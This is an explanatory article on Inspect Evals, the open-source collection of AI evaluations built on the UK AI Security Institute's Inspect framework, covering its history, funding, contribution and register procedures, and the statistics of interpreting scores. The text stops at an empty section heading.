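# Inspect Evals: the open-source collection of AI evaluations built on the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect framework

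## What Inspect Evals is and who runs it

Inspect Evals is an open-source collection of tests for AI models, mostly large language models. Anyone can download and run the tests, which cover subjects including graduate-level science, programming, computer security and a model's readiness to help with crime. They all run on Inspect, a testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. AISI set up the collection in 2024 with Arcadia Impact, a London organisation that runs AI safety programmes, and the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in Toronto. Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, now maintains it.

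People in the field call such a test an evaluation, or "eval". It consists of data, instructions and scoring code, and it measures either what a model can do or what it tends to do. A benchmark is a published evaluation with a fixed set of questions or problems, so that other people can run it on other models and compare the results. To produce a score, a program has to load the questions, put them to the model in a particular wording, collect the answers and mark them. That program is an implementation of the benchmark, and two implementations of the same benchmark can give the same model different scores.

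### Why share an implementation

Researchers who create a benchmark usually release code with it, but that code is often poor and unmaintained. Arcadia Impact, which maintained Inspect Evals through 2025, told potential funders that year that without the collection, testers would have to fall back on "unmaintained research code from individual repos". Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, drew on eight months of the same team's work and reported buggy reference code and papers with missing details. Benchmark authors often leave out settings such as the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. Someone who then rewrites the benchmark and gets a different score can't easily tell whether a bug or a difference in settings caused it.

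Allaire gave a further reason in *Announcing Inspect Evals*, AISI's post introducing the project. Organisations had each been writing their own implementations and keeping them in-house, so they duplicated one another's work, got no peer review and ran fewer evaluations than they would have liked. All these accounts come from people who were building the solution. Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, provides some outside support, although its experience concerns the framework and not the collection. Apollo had written its own framework and run tens of thousands of samples on it, but dropped it after a three-month trial of Inspect. Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* lists avoiding duplicated effort among the reasons.

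Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that sharing implementations also carries a risk. A mistake in a shared implementation affects everyone who uses it, whereas teams writing their own would at least make different mistakes.

### Inspect and the parts of a task

Inspect is a Python package for running evaluations. Inspect Evals is a separate package of ready-made evaluations that require Inspect to run. Testers can also use Inspect on its own and write their evaluations from scratch.

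The unit that Inspect runs is a task, which joins a dataset, a solver and a scorer. An early version of the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* documentation has a simple example. Hannah and Noah are on a patio, where a sweater lies in a bucket. Noah leaves, and Hannah moves the sweater to the pantry. Where will Hannah look for it? The question comes from a set in the style of the Sally-Anne test, with which psychologists check whether a person can work out what somebody else wrongly believes. (Hannah moved the sweater herself, so this one is easy. A question about Noah would be the real test.)

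The dataset holds the story and question as the "input" and the word "pantry" as the "target". Each such pair is one sample. The solver gets an answer from the model. The simplest solver sends the question and collects the reply. The solver in this example tells the model to reason step by step, collects an answer, and then has the model criticise that answer and try again. The scorer compares the result with the target. A model will probably reply with a sentence or two rather than the single word, so the example uses a language model to judge whether the reply means "pantry".

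Two implementations of the same benchmark can therefore give different results. A scorer that accepts only the exact word "pantry" would fail a model that wrote a correct paragraph about Hannah's memory, and a solver without the self-criticism step might catch fewer mistakes. The result can also depend on which model marks the answers. According to the current documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, the standard model-graded scorer has the model under test mark its own answers unless the tester names another model.

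The Hannah's sweater example needs no sandbox (an isolated environment for running commands) because the model only writes text, but other tasks let the model act. In a capture-the-flag task, a common computer security exercise, the model has to find a hidden string of characters, the flag, in a computer system. The solver is an agent, a loop in which the model reasons, runs a command, reads the output and repeats. These commands could damage the tester's machine, so Inspect runs them in a sandbox, often a Docker container, which is a sealed-off system inside the host computer. In the UK AI Security Institute's tutorial, the model gets three attempts and 30 messages, and the scorer checks only whether the flag appears in the model's submitted answer. The tutorial example is a cut-down copy of a task in Inspect Evals.

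The tester chooses a model when starting a task. Inspect can connect to models from more than 20 providers, so testers can use the same implementation to compare different models. Inspect then writes a log with a full transcript of what the model did on each sample. Since a model may answer the same question differently on another try, the tester can also ask for several epochs, or passes over the samples.

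### Origins and growth

Inspect Evals has two launch dates, and both are right because they mark different stages. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* gives May 2024, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released Inspect as open-source software. The evaluations were then a handful of examples showing how the framework worked. Arcadia counts from November 2024, when AISI announced Inspect Evals as a public project in its own right and invited contributions. By the announcement on 13 November, the project had dozens of evaluations, some of them contributed by more than a dozen outside users.

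Abbas and colleagues counted more than 70 evaluations by mid-2025, and Arcadia Impact counted more than 90 in September 2025. In May 2026 the collection had over 120 evaluations with over 200 tasks, according to Inspect Evals. There are more tasks than evaluations because one evaluation can contain several tasks. For example, ARC, a set of grade-school science questions, has an easy task and a challenge task.

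In November 2026, Inspect's documentation advertised more than 200 ready-made evaluations. That number refers to the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Evals* listing, which combines Inspect Evals with Inspect Harbor, a separate package from Meridian Labs, AISI's current partner in developing Inspect. Some benchmarks are in the listing twice. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs for a model to fix, has one entry from each package. Since 8 May 2026, Inspect Evals has listed new evaluations in a register and left their code with their authors instead of adding it to the package.

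The range of subjects is wide, and wider than the word "safety" would suggest. In mid-2025 the maintainers sorted the collection into nine categories, and a later version of the website, the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect Evals*, has twelve, with "Scheming" and "Personality" among the additions. Some of the evaluations are well known:

- GPQA asks multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that are hard to answer by searching the internet. Experts with doctorates in the relevant field get about 65% right.
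- Cybench takes 40 professional-level challenges from computer security competitions.
- AgentHarm gives an AI agent malicious requests, for example for help with fraud or harassment, to see whether it goes along with them.

The collection also includes Thailand's national school-leaving exam, a test of how models weigh animal welfare, and text-editing exercises in Vim.

### Arcadia Impact's contract

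AISI provided the framework and most of the funding, and Arcadia Impact provided people through its AI Safety Engineering Taskforce (ASET), which Justin Olive and Alexandra Abbas had launched. The Vector Institute's contribution is less clear. The project credits it as a founding contributor, but it has no role in the later maintenance described in the Arcadia Impact appeal.

From January 2025, AISI paid ASET under contract to manage the collection. A grant from the foundation Open Philanthropy supported the coordination of volunteers who wrote new implementations. Arcadia also has an alignment research team that works closely with AISI's own, according to Draganov and Robertson's *Learnings from starting an AI safety research team*.

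In autumn 2025 the team consisted of Celia Waggoner, who managed the programme for about 20 hours a week; Jay Bailey, a former AISI research engineer due to start full-time as technical lead in October; and four part-time engineers, at least two of them in Sydney and one in Melbourne. Their planned hours added up to between 109 and 133 a week, or roughly three full-time posts, and Arcadia didn't yet have the money to pay for them.

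### What maintenance cost in 2025

The best evidence of what it costs to maintain such a collection is the appeal that Arcadia Impact published in 2025 on Manifund, a website where donors fund charitable projects. Arcadia Impact was asking for money, so it emphasized the shortfall, but its figures are specific and consistent with each other.

Arcadia valued the work it had delivered for AISI since January at about £110,000. The figure is approximate because the first contract also covered related work. Arcadia expected another £53,000 from AISI for September to November. It had asked AISI to pay for 3.0 full-time staff, up from 1.5, but capacity fell to 1.2 full-time staff because AISI's budget was tight and the new contract price had to include 20% value-added tax.

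Much of the staff's time went on other people's requests. Contributors send in pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code that a maintainer must review before merging them, and users report bugs. Slow replies were a common complaint, so the maintainers had adopted response-time standards:

| Request | Standard in 2025 |
|---|---|
| New pull request | First response within 3 days |
| Follow-up on a pull request | Response within 24 hours |
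| Bug report | Response within 3 days, usually with a fix |

Arcadia estimated from past data that it needed at least 68 hours of software engineering to meet these standards more than 80% of the time, but it expected to have fewer than 45. The appeal gives no period for these hours, but they are presumably weekly, since 1.2 people working 37.5 hours a week make 45. The estimate left out growth in demand and occasional urgent requests from prominent users who needed an answer within a day or so.

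Two contributors' statements in the appeal suggest that the maintainers had been reviewing pull requests reasonably quickly until then. Anthony Duong reported that they had reviewed five of six pull requests within three business days, and Jay Chooi said that reviews usually came within 24 hours. Arcadia had asked for these statements to support its case, though it published all the statements it received.

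A finished evaluation still needs a lot of attention, partly because it depends on other software that keeps changing. When the Hugging Face software that many evaluations use to load their data moved to version 4.0.0, some evaluations stopped working. Arcadia also warned that an evaluation can keep running but behave differently without anyone noticing. Evaluations with agents add sandboxes, which someone has to keep secure and working. The original research code was seldom meant for its current uses, which include government institutes testing models before release.

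Arcadia asked for $50,000 to bridge the gap and got it. The money would bring the three-month budget to £90,000, or about £360,000 a year, and pay for about three full-time staff. Arcadia warned that without the grant it would have to cut either the engineers, which would practically stop most reviews and bug fixes, or the managers who dealt with users and funders. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave the last $20,000, and Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, gave $10,000, both from funds they allocate as grantmakers. Hobbhahn thought the work deserved "hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars" from a large funder, and Nanda agreed that a larger funder should take over in the longer term.

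### Generality Labs, and what AISI keeps

Arcadia's role ended in 2026, or late 2025 at the earliest. Jay, head of technology and standards for the collection and evidently the Jay Bailey of the appeal, wrote in a forum comment no later than April 2026 that Inspect and Inspect Evals had different teams, and that Arcadia still ran the collection under contract to AISI. He also mentioned a restructuring whose outcome was uncertain. Generality Labs had taken over by 25 September 2026, and the package page for the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.22.0* (2026) names it as the maintainer. It was probably involved by May, since the project's explanation of the new register already refers authors to a template that Generality Labs maintains.

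The restructuring seems the most likely cause of the handover, but that is a guess. The page for a more recent release, the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), dated 23 November, describes Generality Labs as a nonprofit that builds tools for evaluating risks and mitigations in frontier AI. It gives no reason for the handover, names no director or funder, and mentions Arcadia only as a founding contributor. It is therefore unclear whether Generality Labs grew out of Arcadia's team, or whether AISI still pays for the work.

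The code for Inspect Evals is still hosted on GitHub in a UK government account, and the package still lists AISI as its author. On PyPI, the public index from which people install Python packages, Inspect Evals and Inspect both appear under the account of JJ Allaire, who wrote the 2024 announcement for AISI. Because the government controls the GitHub account, it should have the final say over who may change the code. The maintainers appear to make the daily decisions themselves. In the *Technical Contribution Guide*, they tell contributors to expect a review within a couple of days, nearly the same promise as in 2025. However, they now accept pull requests only from contributors they have approved beforehand, so fewer people can submit one.

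## How an evaluation is added

Until May 2026, contributors added an evaluation to Inspect Evals by writing an implementation and sending it to the maintainers, who reviewed the code and merged it into the package. Entries in the register now go through much lighter checks. The older procedure still matters to users of the collection because the 120 or so evaluations in the package were added before the change.

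### Choosing and building a benchmark before May 2026

The maintainers wanted benchmarks that researchers already cited and that came from a major AI company, a credible academic group or a well-known evaluation organisation. A benchmark had to be hard enough to separate the best models from each other, and they preferred tasks with tools and several steps to plain questions and answers. They also expected published results for at least one leading model, so that they could check a new implementation against them. They generally turned down evaluations that an individual had designed and nobody else had published or adopted. These criteria are still in the *Technical Contribution Guide*, but people who register an evaluation no longer have to meet them.

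Some of the implementations were written by groups of 5 to 10 volunteer engineers, who each worked for five weeks under one project manager. According to Abbas and colleagues, the volunteers spent the first week getting to know the project and then wrote a Benchmark Development Plan, which set out what the evaluation would cover, how it would score answers and how its author would verify it. The project manager and another volunteer reviewed the plan before coding began. The engineers then worked in pairs and ran each other's implementations on part of the data. People outside these groups followed a written guide and could pick from a list of benchmarks that the maintainers particularly wanted.

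Under Inspect Evals' *Benchmark Implementation Methodology*, contributors planning an evaluation had to consider whether models had probably seen the questions in training, what score a model could get by guessing, and how somebody might misuse the evaluation. The maintainers also recommended keeping a dated log of design decisions, with the reason for each and its likely effect on the results.

For testing, the Inspect Evals maintainers followed a standard that AISI had written for its own evaluations of autonomous agents. *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*, by Black, Arbeid and colleagues, requires unit tests (short programs that each check one piece of code) for every custom tool and scorer. It also calls for proof that a leading model or a person can complete at least one sample, and for someone to read the logs of a trial run. The logs matter because a model that can't open a file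 due to a broken tool scores zero, just like a model that lacks the skill. The maintainers also looked for the opposite fault, where a model earns marks through some trick.

By early 2026, contributors had to submit more documentation than before. Inspect Evals' *Evaluation Checklist* required a summary of a code review, a report on whether the evaluation's name accurately described what it measured, and an analysis of the transcripts for each model in the trial. The maintainers recommended using AI agents to produce these, and warned that doing it by hand was "quite a lot of work". A human maintainer then reviewed the code, usually within a few days, and merged it once satisfied.

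### Checking an implementation against published scores

The main test of an implementation was whether it gave the same scores as the original. Contributors ran leading models on some of the data, and the results had to be within 5% of the reference result. A larger gap required investigation. Such gaps were fairly common because some settings were unpublished.

Contributors could rarely afford enough samples to apply this rule. Abbas and colleagues told them to run the entire dataset if feasible, but many used a random subset, with a limit of $100 or 10–20% of the data. In early 2026, Inspect Evals' *AGENTS.md*, a file of instructions for AI coding agents, set a smaller budget of $5 per model, or the full dataset if that was cheaper. The trial was to cover three models from at least two companies, with at least 20 samples. Contributors published the results with the evaluation as an evaluation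 report, a small table of each model's score, standard error and running time.

The uncertainty is easy to work out. If a model answers a proportion *p* of questions correctly, and a contributor tests it on *n* randomly chosen questions, the 95% interval is roughly 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) on either side of the score. For a model that gets 60% right:

| Samples | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 20 | ±21 percentage points |
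| 50 | ±14 points |
| 100 | ±10 points |
| 370 | ±5 points |

SWE-bench Verified has 500 software bugs, so 10–20% of the data is 50 to 100 samples. Even 100 samples give an interval twice as wide as the rule allows. This assumes "5%" means five percentage points, which is the more lenient reading. If it means 5% of the score, the margin at 60% accuracy is three points, and a contributor would need over 1,000 samples.

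With 20 samples, a score within five points of 60% means 11, 12 or 13 correct answers. A correct implementation would score in that range only about half the time. An implementation with a bug that lowered the model's true accuracy to 45% would still do so about 23% of the time. So if the 5% rule still applied in 2026, the score from a minimum-size trial would be weak evidence of whether an implementation was correct.

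Five dollars would not usually have paid for 370 samples either. The maintainers listed a price of $12 per million output tokens for Gemini 3 Pro (a token is a word or part of a word). At that price, $5 buys about 417,000 tokens, or about 1,100 per sample, before counting the cost of the questions. The maintainers expected Gemini's reasoning models to use about ten times as many tokens as the other models.

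Abbas and colleagues described the 20-sample minimum as a requirement for "error testing", and it is more useful for that. A broken tool that spoils every sample will show up immediately. A fault that affects one sample in ten has an 88% chance of appearing at least once in 20 samples, but a fault that affects one in a hundred has only an 18% chance. They acknowledged that small subsets could miss rare but important cases. They also pointed out that in some agent evaluations a model may fail every sample, in which case the score reveals almost nothing about the implementation and someone has to read the logs. I'd therefore give more weight to reading the transcripts than to the 5% rule.

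### Why the project stopped taking code

All the evaluations in the package share one Python installation, which can normally hold only one version of each software library. If two evaluations need different versions of the same library, they can't both work.

In 2025, some evaluations broke when version 4.0.0 of Hugging Face's `datasets` library dropped support for loading scripts, which were small programs, included with some datasets, that the library used to read them. NelsonGc reported in *Datasets 4.0.0 RuntimeError* that GAIA, a test for general-purpose AI assistants and one of the benchmarks in Inspect Evals, would no longer load. Someone replied that nobody had yet had time to fix the dataset, and another user then offered a converted copy that needed no script.

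Keeping the whole package on the old version of the library would have broken evaluations that needed a newer one. By November 2026 the package required version 4.8.5 or later, according to the UK AI Security Institute's release page. Another evaluation, SciKnowEval, still can't run on Python 3.13 or 3.14 because of a library it depends on. Giving each evaluation its own isolated installation would avoid such conflicts, but the maintainers thought the available tools for this made evaluations too awkward to run.

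*About the Register* explains that only thorough checks could assure users that an evaluation was reliable, but that requiring them for every submission created "unreasonable amounts of friction". The Inspect Evals team was also short of staff.

The Inspect Evals maintainers cited Helm as a precedent. Helm installs software on Kubernetes, a system for running applications across many computers, using packages called charts. Volunteers used to keep the charts in one shared repository. When the Helm project retired that repository, it explained that the number of charts had grown from about 100 to more than 300, while the volunteers had no more time than before, despite many attempts to automate the work. Chart authors moved their charts to their own repositories, and people can now find them through a central website, Artifact Hub.

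Inspect Evals had reached a similar size, so the comparison is reasonable for workload. It is weaker for quality, because a user will often notice when a chart fails to install, whereas a faulty evaluation may run to the end and produce a believable score.

### Registering an evaluation

An author who wants to register an evaluation first needs a public GitHub repository, which the project calls the upstream repository. The register guide from Inspect Evals lists three technical requirements for it:

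- It has a `pyproject.toml` file, which standard Python tools use to install the code.
- It declares Inspect as a dependency, so that installing the evaluation also installs Inspect.
- It marks each task with Inspect's `@task` label, so that Inspect can find it.

The entry is a short text file called `eval.yaml`. It lists the evaluation's title and description, the repository's address, the names and locations of the tasks, and the people who maintain them. Authors can include an evaluation report with their results. A script then turns the file into a page in the Inspect Evals documentation, with commands for downloading and running the evaluation.

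The file also names a pinned commit, which is one saved state of the code. Git, the system that records the code's history, gives each commit a 40-character identifier. If the author later changes the scorer, people who follow the register's instructions still get the old one until somebody updates the entry. Whoever updates it vouches for the new version. The maintainers suggest, but don't require, producing new results if the evaluation's behaviour has changed.

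Each submission goes through two sets of checks. Ordinary software runs the simple ones, and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, reads the code for the rest:

| Check | What it looks for | Result of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Size | At most 10 new entries in one submission | Blocks the entry |
| Format | A valid `eval.yaml` with all required fields | Blocks the entry |
| Access | A public GitHub repository | Blocks the entry |
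| Commit | A full identifier that exists in that repository | Blocks the entry |
| Duplicate | No existing evaluation or task with the same name | Blocks the entry |
| Task function (Claude) | The listed tasks exist where the entry places them | Blocks unless a maintainer overrides |
| Runnability (Claude) | Each task has a dataset and a scorer and uses Inspect | Blocks unless a maintainer overrides |
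| Accuracy (Claude) | The title and description match the code | Blocks unless a maintainer overrides |
| Security (Claude) | No signs of harmful or unsafe code | Blocks unless a maintainer overrides |
| Similar name (Claude) | Existing evaluations with similar names or titles | Warns only |

The security check covers cryptocurrency mining, theft of passwords or keys, and code that runs arbitrary commands. It also blocks evaluations that run a model's code on the user's machine instead of in a sandbox. The check is important because users of the register download and run code that strangers wrote.

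An author who fails a check can fix the problem and try again, which is the only option for the simple checks. An author who thinks one of Claude's blocks is mistaken can comment `/appeal` to alert the maintainers. A maintainer can waive any of Claude's blocks, including a security block.

For the runnability check, Claude confirms that the code has the right parts, but the guide doesn't mention a trial run. Claude also doesn't review changes made only to the evaluation report, so an author can add new results to an entry without Claude's review. No check compares the scores with a published reference. An evaluation can also be added without meeting the project's wider standards for design, scoring and testing. The maintainers planned to show users how well each evaluation meets those standards, and were considering making some minimum standards mandatory.

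### Pinned data and outside submissions

The project's pages are inconsistent about whether authors must also pin external assets, the datasets and other files that an evaluation downloads. The register guide omits pinning from its three requirements, but *About the Register* lists it as a fourth. *About the Register* appears to be more recent, so it is safer to treat pinning as required, although none of the published checks test for it.

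A pinned commit fixes the code, but the questions can still change if that code downloads the latest copy of a dataset. Inspect Evals' *Best Practices for Evaluations* tells authors to request a specific saved version of any dataset from Hugging Face or GitHub.

The instructions for submitting an entry conflict as well. According to the register guide, authors should open a pull request. But the UK AI Security Institute's release page for September 2026 shows that the rule restricting pull requests to pre-approved contributors was in force by then. Everyone else should follow *About the Register* and open a "Register Eval Submission" issue, a request form on the project's GitHub page. Someone with approval presumably then creates the pull request that starts the checks.

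The same restriction applies to repairs. The *Technical Contribution Guide* still invites bug fixes from the public, but the newer rule overrides it. An outsider who finds a fault in an evaluation should open an issue and upload Inspect logs that show the fault, so that the maintainers can judge its cause and severity. Developers who have registered an evaluation can repair their own code at any time, but the register will point to the old version until someone updates the entry.

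Approved contributors who change code in the package must still add unit tests for any significant change, run the evaluation on a few samples and, where relevant, read the transcripts. An AI model reviews each pull request before a maintainer does.

### Rules on AI-written code

The maintainers encourage contributors to use AI coding agents, but a human has to review and test all AI-written production code before submitting it. An agent may open a pull request only as a draft, and its user must review the draft before marking it as ready.

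The rules for conversation are stricter. AI may write the first description of a pull request and answer comments labelled as AI, but contributors must write their own replies to human reviewers. The maintainers don't want to converse with an unlabelled AI, and they promise to label their own AI-generated comments. If a user tells an agent to comment anyway, the agent should sign the comment with its name.

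The maintainers believe that people and agents currently do better work together than either does alone. Under their instructions, an agent bringing an older evaluation up to standard works through the checklist and rates its confidence that it understands each item. If its confidence is low, it leaves the item alone and records the question for a human.

These rules cover contributions to the project's own repository but don't appear to cover code in upstream repositories. An author could therefore register an evaluation that an AI wrote and no human had reviewed, in which case Claude might be the first to examine it.

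### What the change gained and lost

The register solves the worst of the dependency problem, because users install each registered evaluation separately and an update to one can't break another. The requirements don't oblige authors to fix the versions of the libraries they use, so a change like the one in `datasets` 4.0.0 could still break a registered evaluation, but the failure wouldn't spread to other evaluations. The register is less convenient for users, who have to download and install each evaluation instead of getting the whole collection in one package. The evaluations already in the package still share an installation and can still conflict.

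A researcher can now get an unpublished evaluation listed in the register without a reputation, a reference score or weeks of review. But researchers now need prior approval to submit a fix for somebody else's evaluation in the package.

The main drawback is that review is no longer mandatory. People used to question an evaluation's design before anyone wrote the code, and to read transcripts for broken tools and undeserved marks. Losing the old score comparison matters less, because it was often too small to prove much. A registered evaluation may have had equally careful review from its authors, or none at all, and its inclusion in the register doesn't show which.

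## Running an evaluation and judging the score

### Installing and running

A tester needs Python (preferably version 3.11 or 3.12) and an account with a model provider. The UK AI Security Institute recommends 35 GB of disk space for the package and its datasets, and another 65 GB for evaluations that use Docker. Most evaluations need about 0.5 GB of memory, but a few that use Docker need up to 32 GB.

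One command installs the package:

```text
pip install inspect-evals
```

The tester then picks a task from the documentation, where each evaluation has a page with its commands and options. Some evaluations need extra software. For MLE-bench, which enters models in machine learning competitions, the tester installs `inspect-evals[mle_bench]` instead. The model provider's access key goes in a settings file named `.env`. After that, this command puts ten of ARC's easy science questions to a small OpenAI model:

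```text
inspect eval inspect_evals/arc_easy --model openai/gpt-5-nano --limit 10
```

Running ten samples with `--limit 10` is a cheap way to check whether the API key, dataset and scorer work. Without the limit, Inspect runs the whole dataset.

Under Inspect Evals' *Configurability Standard for inspect_evals tasks*, every task should work with a plain command like this one. But the default settings don't always match those in the benchmark's paper. For example, the paper's settings for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, are in separate configuration files, which a tester has to load to compare a score with the published ones.

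### Reading the log

Inspect prints the score and saves a log in a folder named `logs`, which the tester can open with `inspect view`. Inspect also writes a log when a run fails, so the first thing to check is the log's status. The command `inspect eval-retry` resumes a failed run and normally reuses the samples that finished. The UK AI Security Institute's *Log Files* warns testers to retry only logs they trust, because a retry runs code that the log names.

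Judging a score also involves checking how many samples it covers. Under the UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Policy*, wrong answers, answers in the wrong format and detected refusals normally count as zero. But a sample is left out of the score if it ends in an error or if the grading model's reply contains no usable grade. By default, Inspect stops a run at the first error, but the tester can set it to continue.

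Suppose a model gets 50 samples right and 30 wrong, and another 20 go unscored. Inspect reports 50/80, or 62.5%. If those 20 were long, hard problems that crashed the sandbox, the model's real score on the full set might be closer to 50%. Readers can't see this from the percentage alone, but they can check the log for how many samples Inspect scored.

### Running a registered evaluation

For a registered evaluation, the tester copies the upstream repository, switches to the pinned commit, installs the evaluation and runs its task file. The commands on its documentation page look roughly like this:

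```text
git clone REPOSITORY_ADDRESS my_eval
cd my_eval
git checkout PINNED_COMMIT
uv sync
uv run inspect eval TASK_FILE --model MODEL
```

`uv` installs Python packages, and `uv sync` creates an installation for this evaluation alone. A tester who skips the `git checkout` line gets the author's latest code instead of the pinned version.

The results on an evaluation's page may come from an older commit than the pinned one. Inspect Evals lets authors record the commit used for each result, and a tester who can't reproduce a score should check that commit first.

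### What to report

EvalEval, a project on how people report AI evaluations, found complete documentation of the set-up for only about 3% of the scores in its collection. Someone who wants to repeat a run of an Inspect evaluation needs to know:

- the versions of `inspect-evals`, `inspect_ai` and the task (for a registered evaluation, the repository and commit take the place of the `inspect-evals` version)
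- the model's full name, with its date if it has one, and settings such as temperature
- which samples the tester used, and how many dropped out
- the number of epochs and the rule for combining them
- the solver, including its tools and any limits on time, messages or tokens
- the grading model, if there was one, and its instructions

Scores can change with the version of Inspect, which is easy to overlook. In October 2026, version 0.3.278 changed the order of text and images in some prompts, and the UK AI Security Institute warned in its *Changelog* that "baselines may shift on rerun". Version 0.3.277, released three days earlier, fixed two scorers that gave full marks whenever the target answer reduced to an empty string. The November release of Inspect Evals accepts any version of Inspect from 0.3.285 onwards, so two testers with that release can have different versions of Inspect.

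Publishing the whole log would cover most of this list, but it would also put the questions and answers online, where future models might train on them.

### Task versions

Each task in the package has a version in the form N-X, such as 2-A. Under Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning*, new tasks start at 1-A. The number goes up when a change could give the same model a different score. The letter advances when a change to the task's options could break existing commands. Neither part goes back, so 1-C can become 2-C or 2-D but never 2-A.

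Suppose the task with Hannah's sweater is at version 1-A and its scorer accepts only the exact word "pantry". If the maintainers change the scorer to also accept "in the pantry", models will score higher without having improved. The task becomes version 2-A, and its scores aren't comparable with those from 1-A.

Suppose a maintainer renames the task's `max_toks` option to `max_tokens`. Scores stay the same, but any script that uses the old name will fail, so the task's version becomes 2-B. Adding an option also changes the letter, because a command that uses the new option won't work on the older version.

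Inspect's logs record only the version number as `task_version` and keep the full version label in the task's metadata. Tasks in the same evaluation share one changelog, and the maintainers raise their versions together, so a task's version number can rise even if its scoring hasn't changed.

MLE-bench went from 3-A to 4-B in February 2026, when the maintainers lengthened the time limit and added settings for processors and memory. Inspect Evals' *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task* compares GPT-4o's results on the two versions:

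| Result | Version 3-A | Version 4-B |
|---|---|---|
| Above the median | 45.5% (standard error 10.6) | 59.1% (standard error 10.5) |
| Won any medal | 18.2% (standard error 8.2) | 31.8% (standard error 9.9) |

Inspect Evals attributes the higher scores to the longer time limit. That is plausible, but the percentages are consistent with a set of 22 competitions, which would make each rise a difference of three competitions. If we treat the two runs as independent, the 13.6-point rise in the first row has a standard error of about 15 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

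To run an old version of a task, a tester finds the last commit before the newer version and installs the package from that commit. This restores the old task but not the old version of Inspect, which the tester also has to install.

### Combining repeated attempts

When a task runs for several epochs, Inspect combines each sample's scores into one, by default by taking their mean. The Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB) instead counts a challenge as solved if any of 10 attempts succeeds. It has 11 computer security and programming challenges, such as finding three hidden user accounts on a system.

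If a model has a 30% chance of success on each attempt, the mean will be about 0.30. The chance that all ten attempts fail is 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.03, so under 3CB's rule the model scores about 0.97. The UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Metrics* lists other rules, which would give this model very different scores:

| Rule for ten attempts | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Mean of all attempts | 0.30 |
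| At least one success | 0.97 |
| At least five successes | 0.15 |
| Ten successes out of ten | 0.000006 |

The number of attempts matters too. With five attempts instead of ten, the model would score 0.83 under the "at least one" rule.

3CB's "at least one" rule makes sense for an attacker who can keep trying until something works, but the mean is better for someone who will ask only once. The rule is also poor at separating strong models. A model that succeeds 60% of the time would score 0.9999, and one that succeeds 30% of the time would still score 0.97.

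The documentation conflicts on how to change the number of attempts. Inspect Evals' *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* warns that setting `--epochs` alone brings back the mean. Inspect's current documentation says that `--epochs` alone keeps the task's own rule. It is safest to set both:

```text
inspect eval inspect_evals/threecb --model MODEL --epochs 5 --epochs-reducer at_least_1
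```

Even with the right rule, scores from this implementation aren't directly comparable with the paper's, because the prompts and the way the model communicates with the system differ. GPT-4o scored 0.818 here on a single attempt per challenge, compared with an average of 0.73 in the paper. With only 11 challenges, the standard error is 0.116, so chance alone could explain the gap.

### When more epochs stop helping

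A score is uncertain for two reasons. The model may answer the same question differently next time, and a different set of questions might have been easier or harder. More epochs reduce only the first kind of uncertainty. For *n* questions and *K* epochs, averaged by the mean, the standard error is:

SE = √((Var(x̄) + E[σᵢ²]/*K*) / *n*)

Here σᵢ² is how much the model's score on question *i* varies between attempts, and E[σᵢ²] is the average of σᵢ² over all questions. Var(x̄) is how much the average score varies from question to question.

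Abbas and colleagues suggest running 100 random samples for 10 epochs to estimate E[σᵢ²] and Var(x̄). They then choose a number of epochs, *K*, large enough to make E[σᵢ²]/*K* much smaller than Var(x̄), a rule from Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). More epochs than that cost money and add little precision.

As an invented example, take a model that averages 60%, with Var(x̄) = 0.16 and E[σᵢ²] = 0.08:

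| Questions | Epochs | Answers to pay for | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 4.9 points |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 4.5 points |
| 100 | 4 | 400 | 4.2 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 4.1 points |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 2.4 points |

Here, four epochs reduce E[σᵢ²]/*K* to an eighth of Var(x̄), and six more hardly help. Running 400 different questions costs the same as the four epochs and halves the original error. A tester with unused questions should usually run those before repeating any. 3CB has only 11 challenges, however, so repeats are the only option.

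### Comparing two models

Suppose two models answer the same 400 questions. Model A gets 280 right (70%) and model B gets 264 right (66%). Is A really better?

Abbas and colleagues describe two ways to find out. The unpaired method treats the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions, and combines their standard errors:

SE(unpaired) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)²)

The standard errors are 2.29 and 2.37 points, which combine to 3.30 for the difference. The 95% interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about −2.5 to +10.5 points, so B could be the better model.

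The paired method compares the models question by question. Suppose only A got 36 of the questions right and only B got 20 right. On the other 344, both were right or both were wrong. Each question gets a difference *d* of +1, −1 or 0, and the standard error depends on the spread of those differences:

SE(paired) = SD(*d*) / √*N*

The standard deviation is 0.372, and dividing it by √400 gives a standard error of 1.86 points. The interval now runs from about +0.4 to +7.6 points, so A appears better, though perhaps by very little.

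The paired interval is narrower because a question that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other. The unpaired method treats this shared variation in difficulty as noise. The paired method removes it but requires both models' results on every question, so you can't calculate a paired interval from two leaderboard percentages alone.

The Institute's documentation suggests a cruder check: whether the two models' own intervals overlap. In this example they overlap a lot, running from 65.5% to 74.5% and from 61.4% to 70.6%. A tester who used only this check would miss the difference.

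Comparing many models is harder. Ten models make 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally good, about two pairs would still show a "significant" difference at the 95% level. Abbas and colleagues consider this an unsolved problem for their method, and object to leaderboards that rank models by average score without error bars.

All these formulas assume that the questions are independent. If several questions are closely related, the tester should set Inspect to group them when it calculates the standard error. The formulas also can't reveal that a grading model grades by the wrong standard. When a model judges a comparison, Inspect Evals recommends having people or a stronger judge mark 50 to 100 answers, and using those marks to correct the model's scores.

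### Using the same prompt for every model

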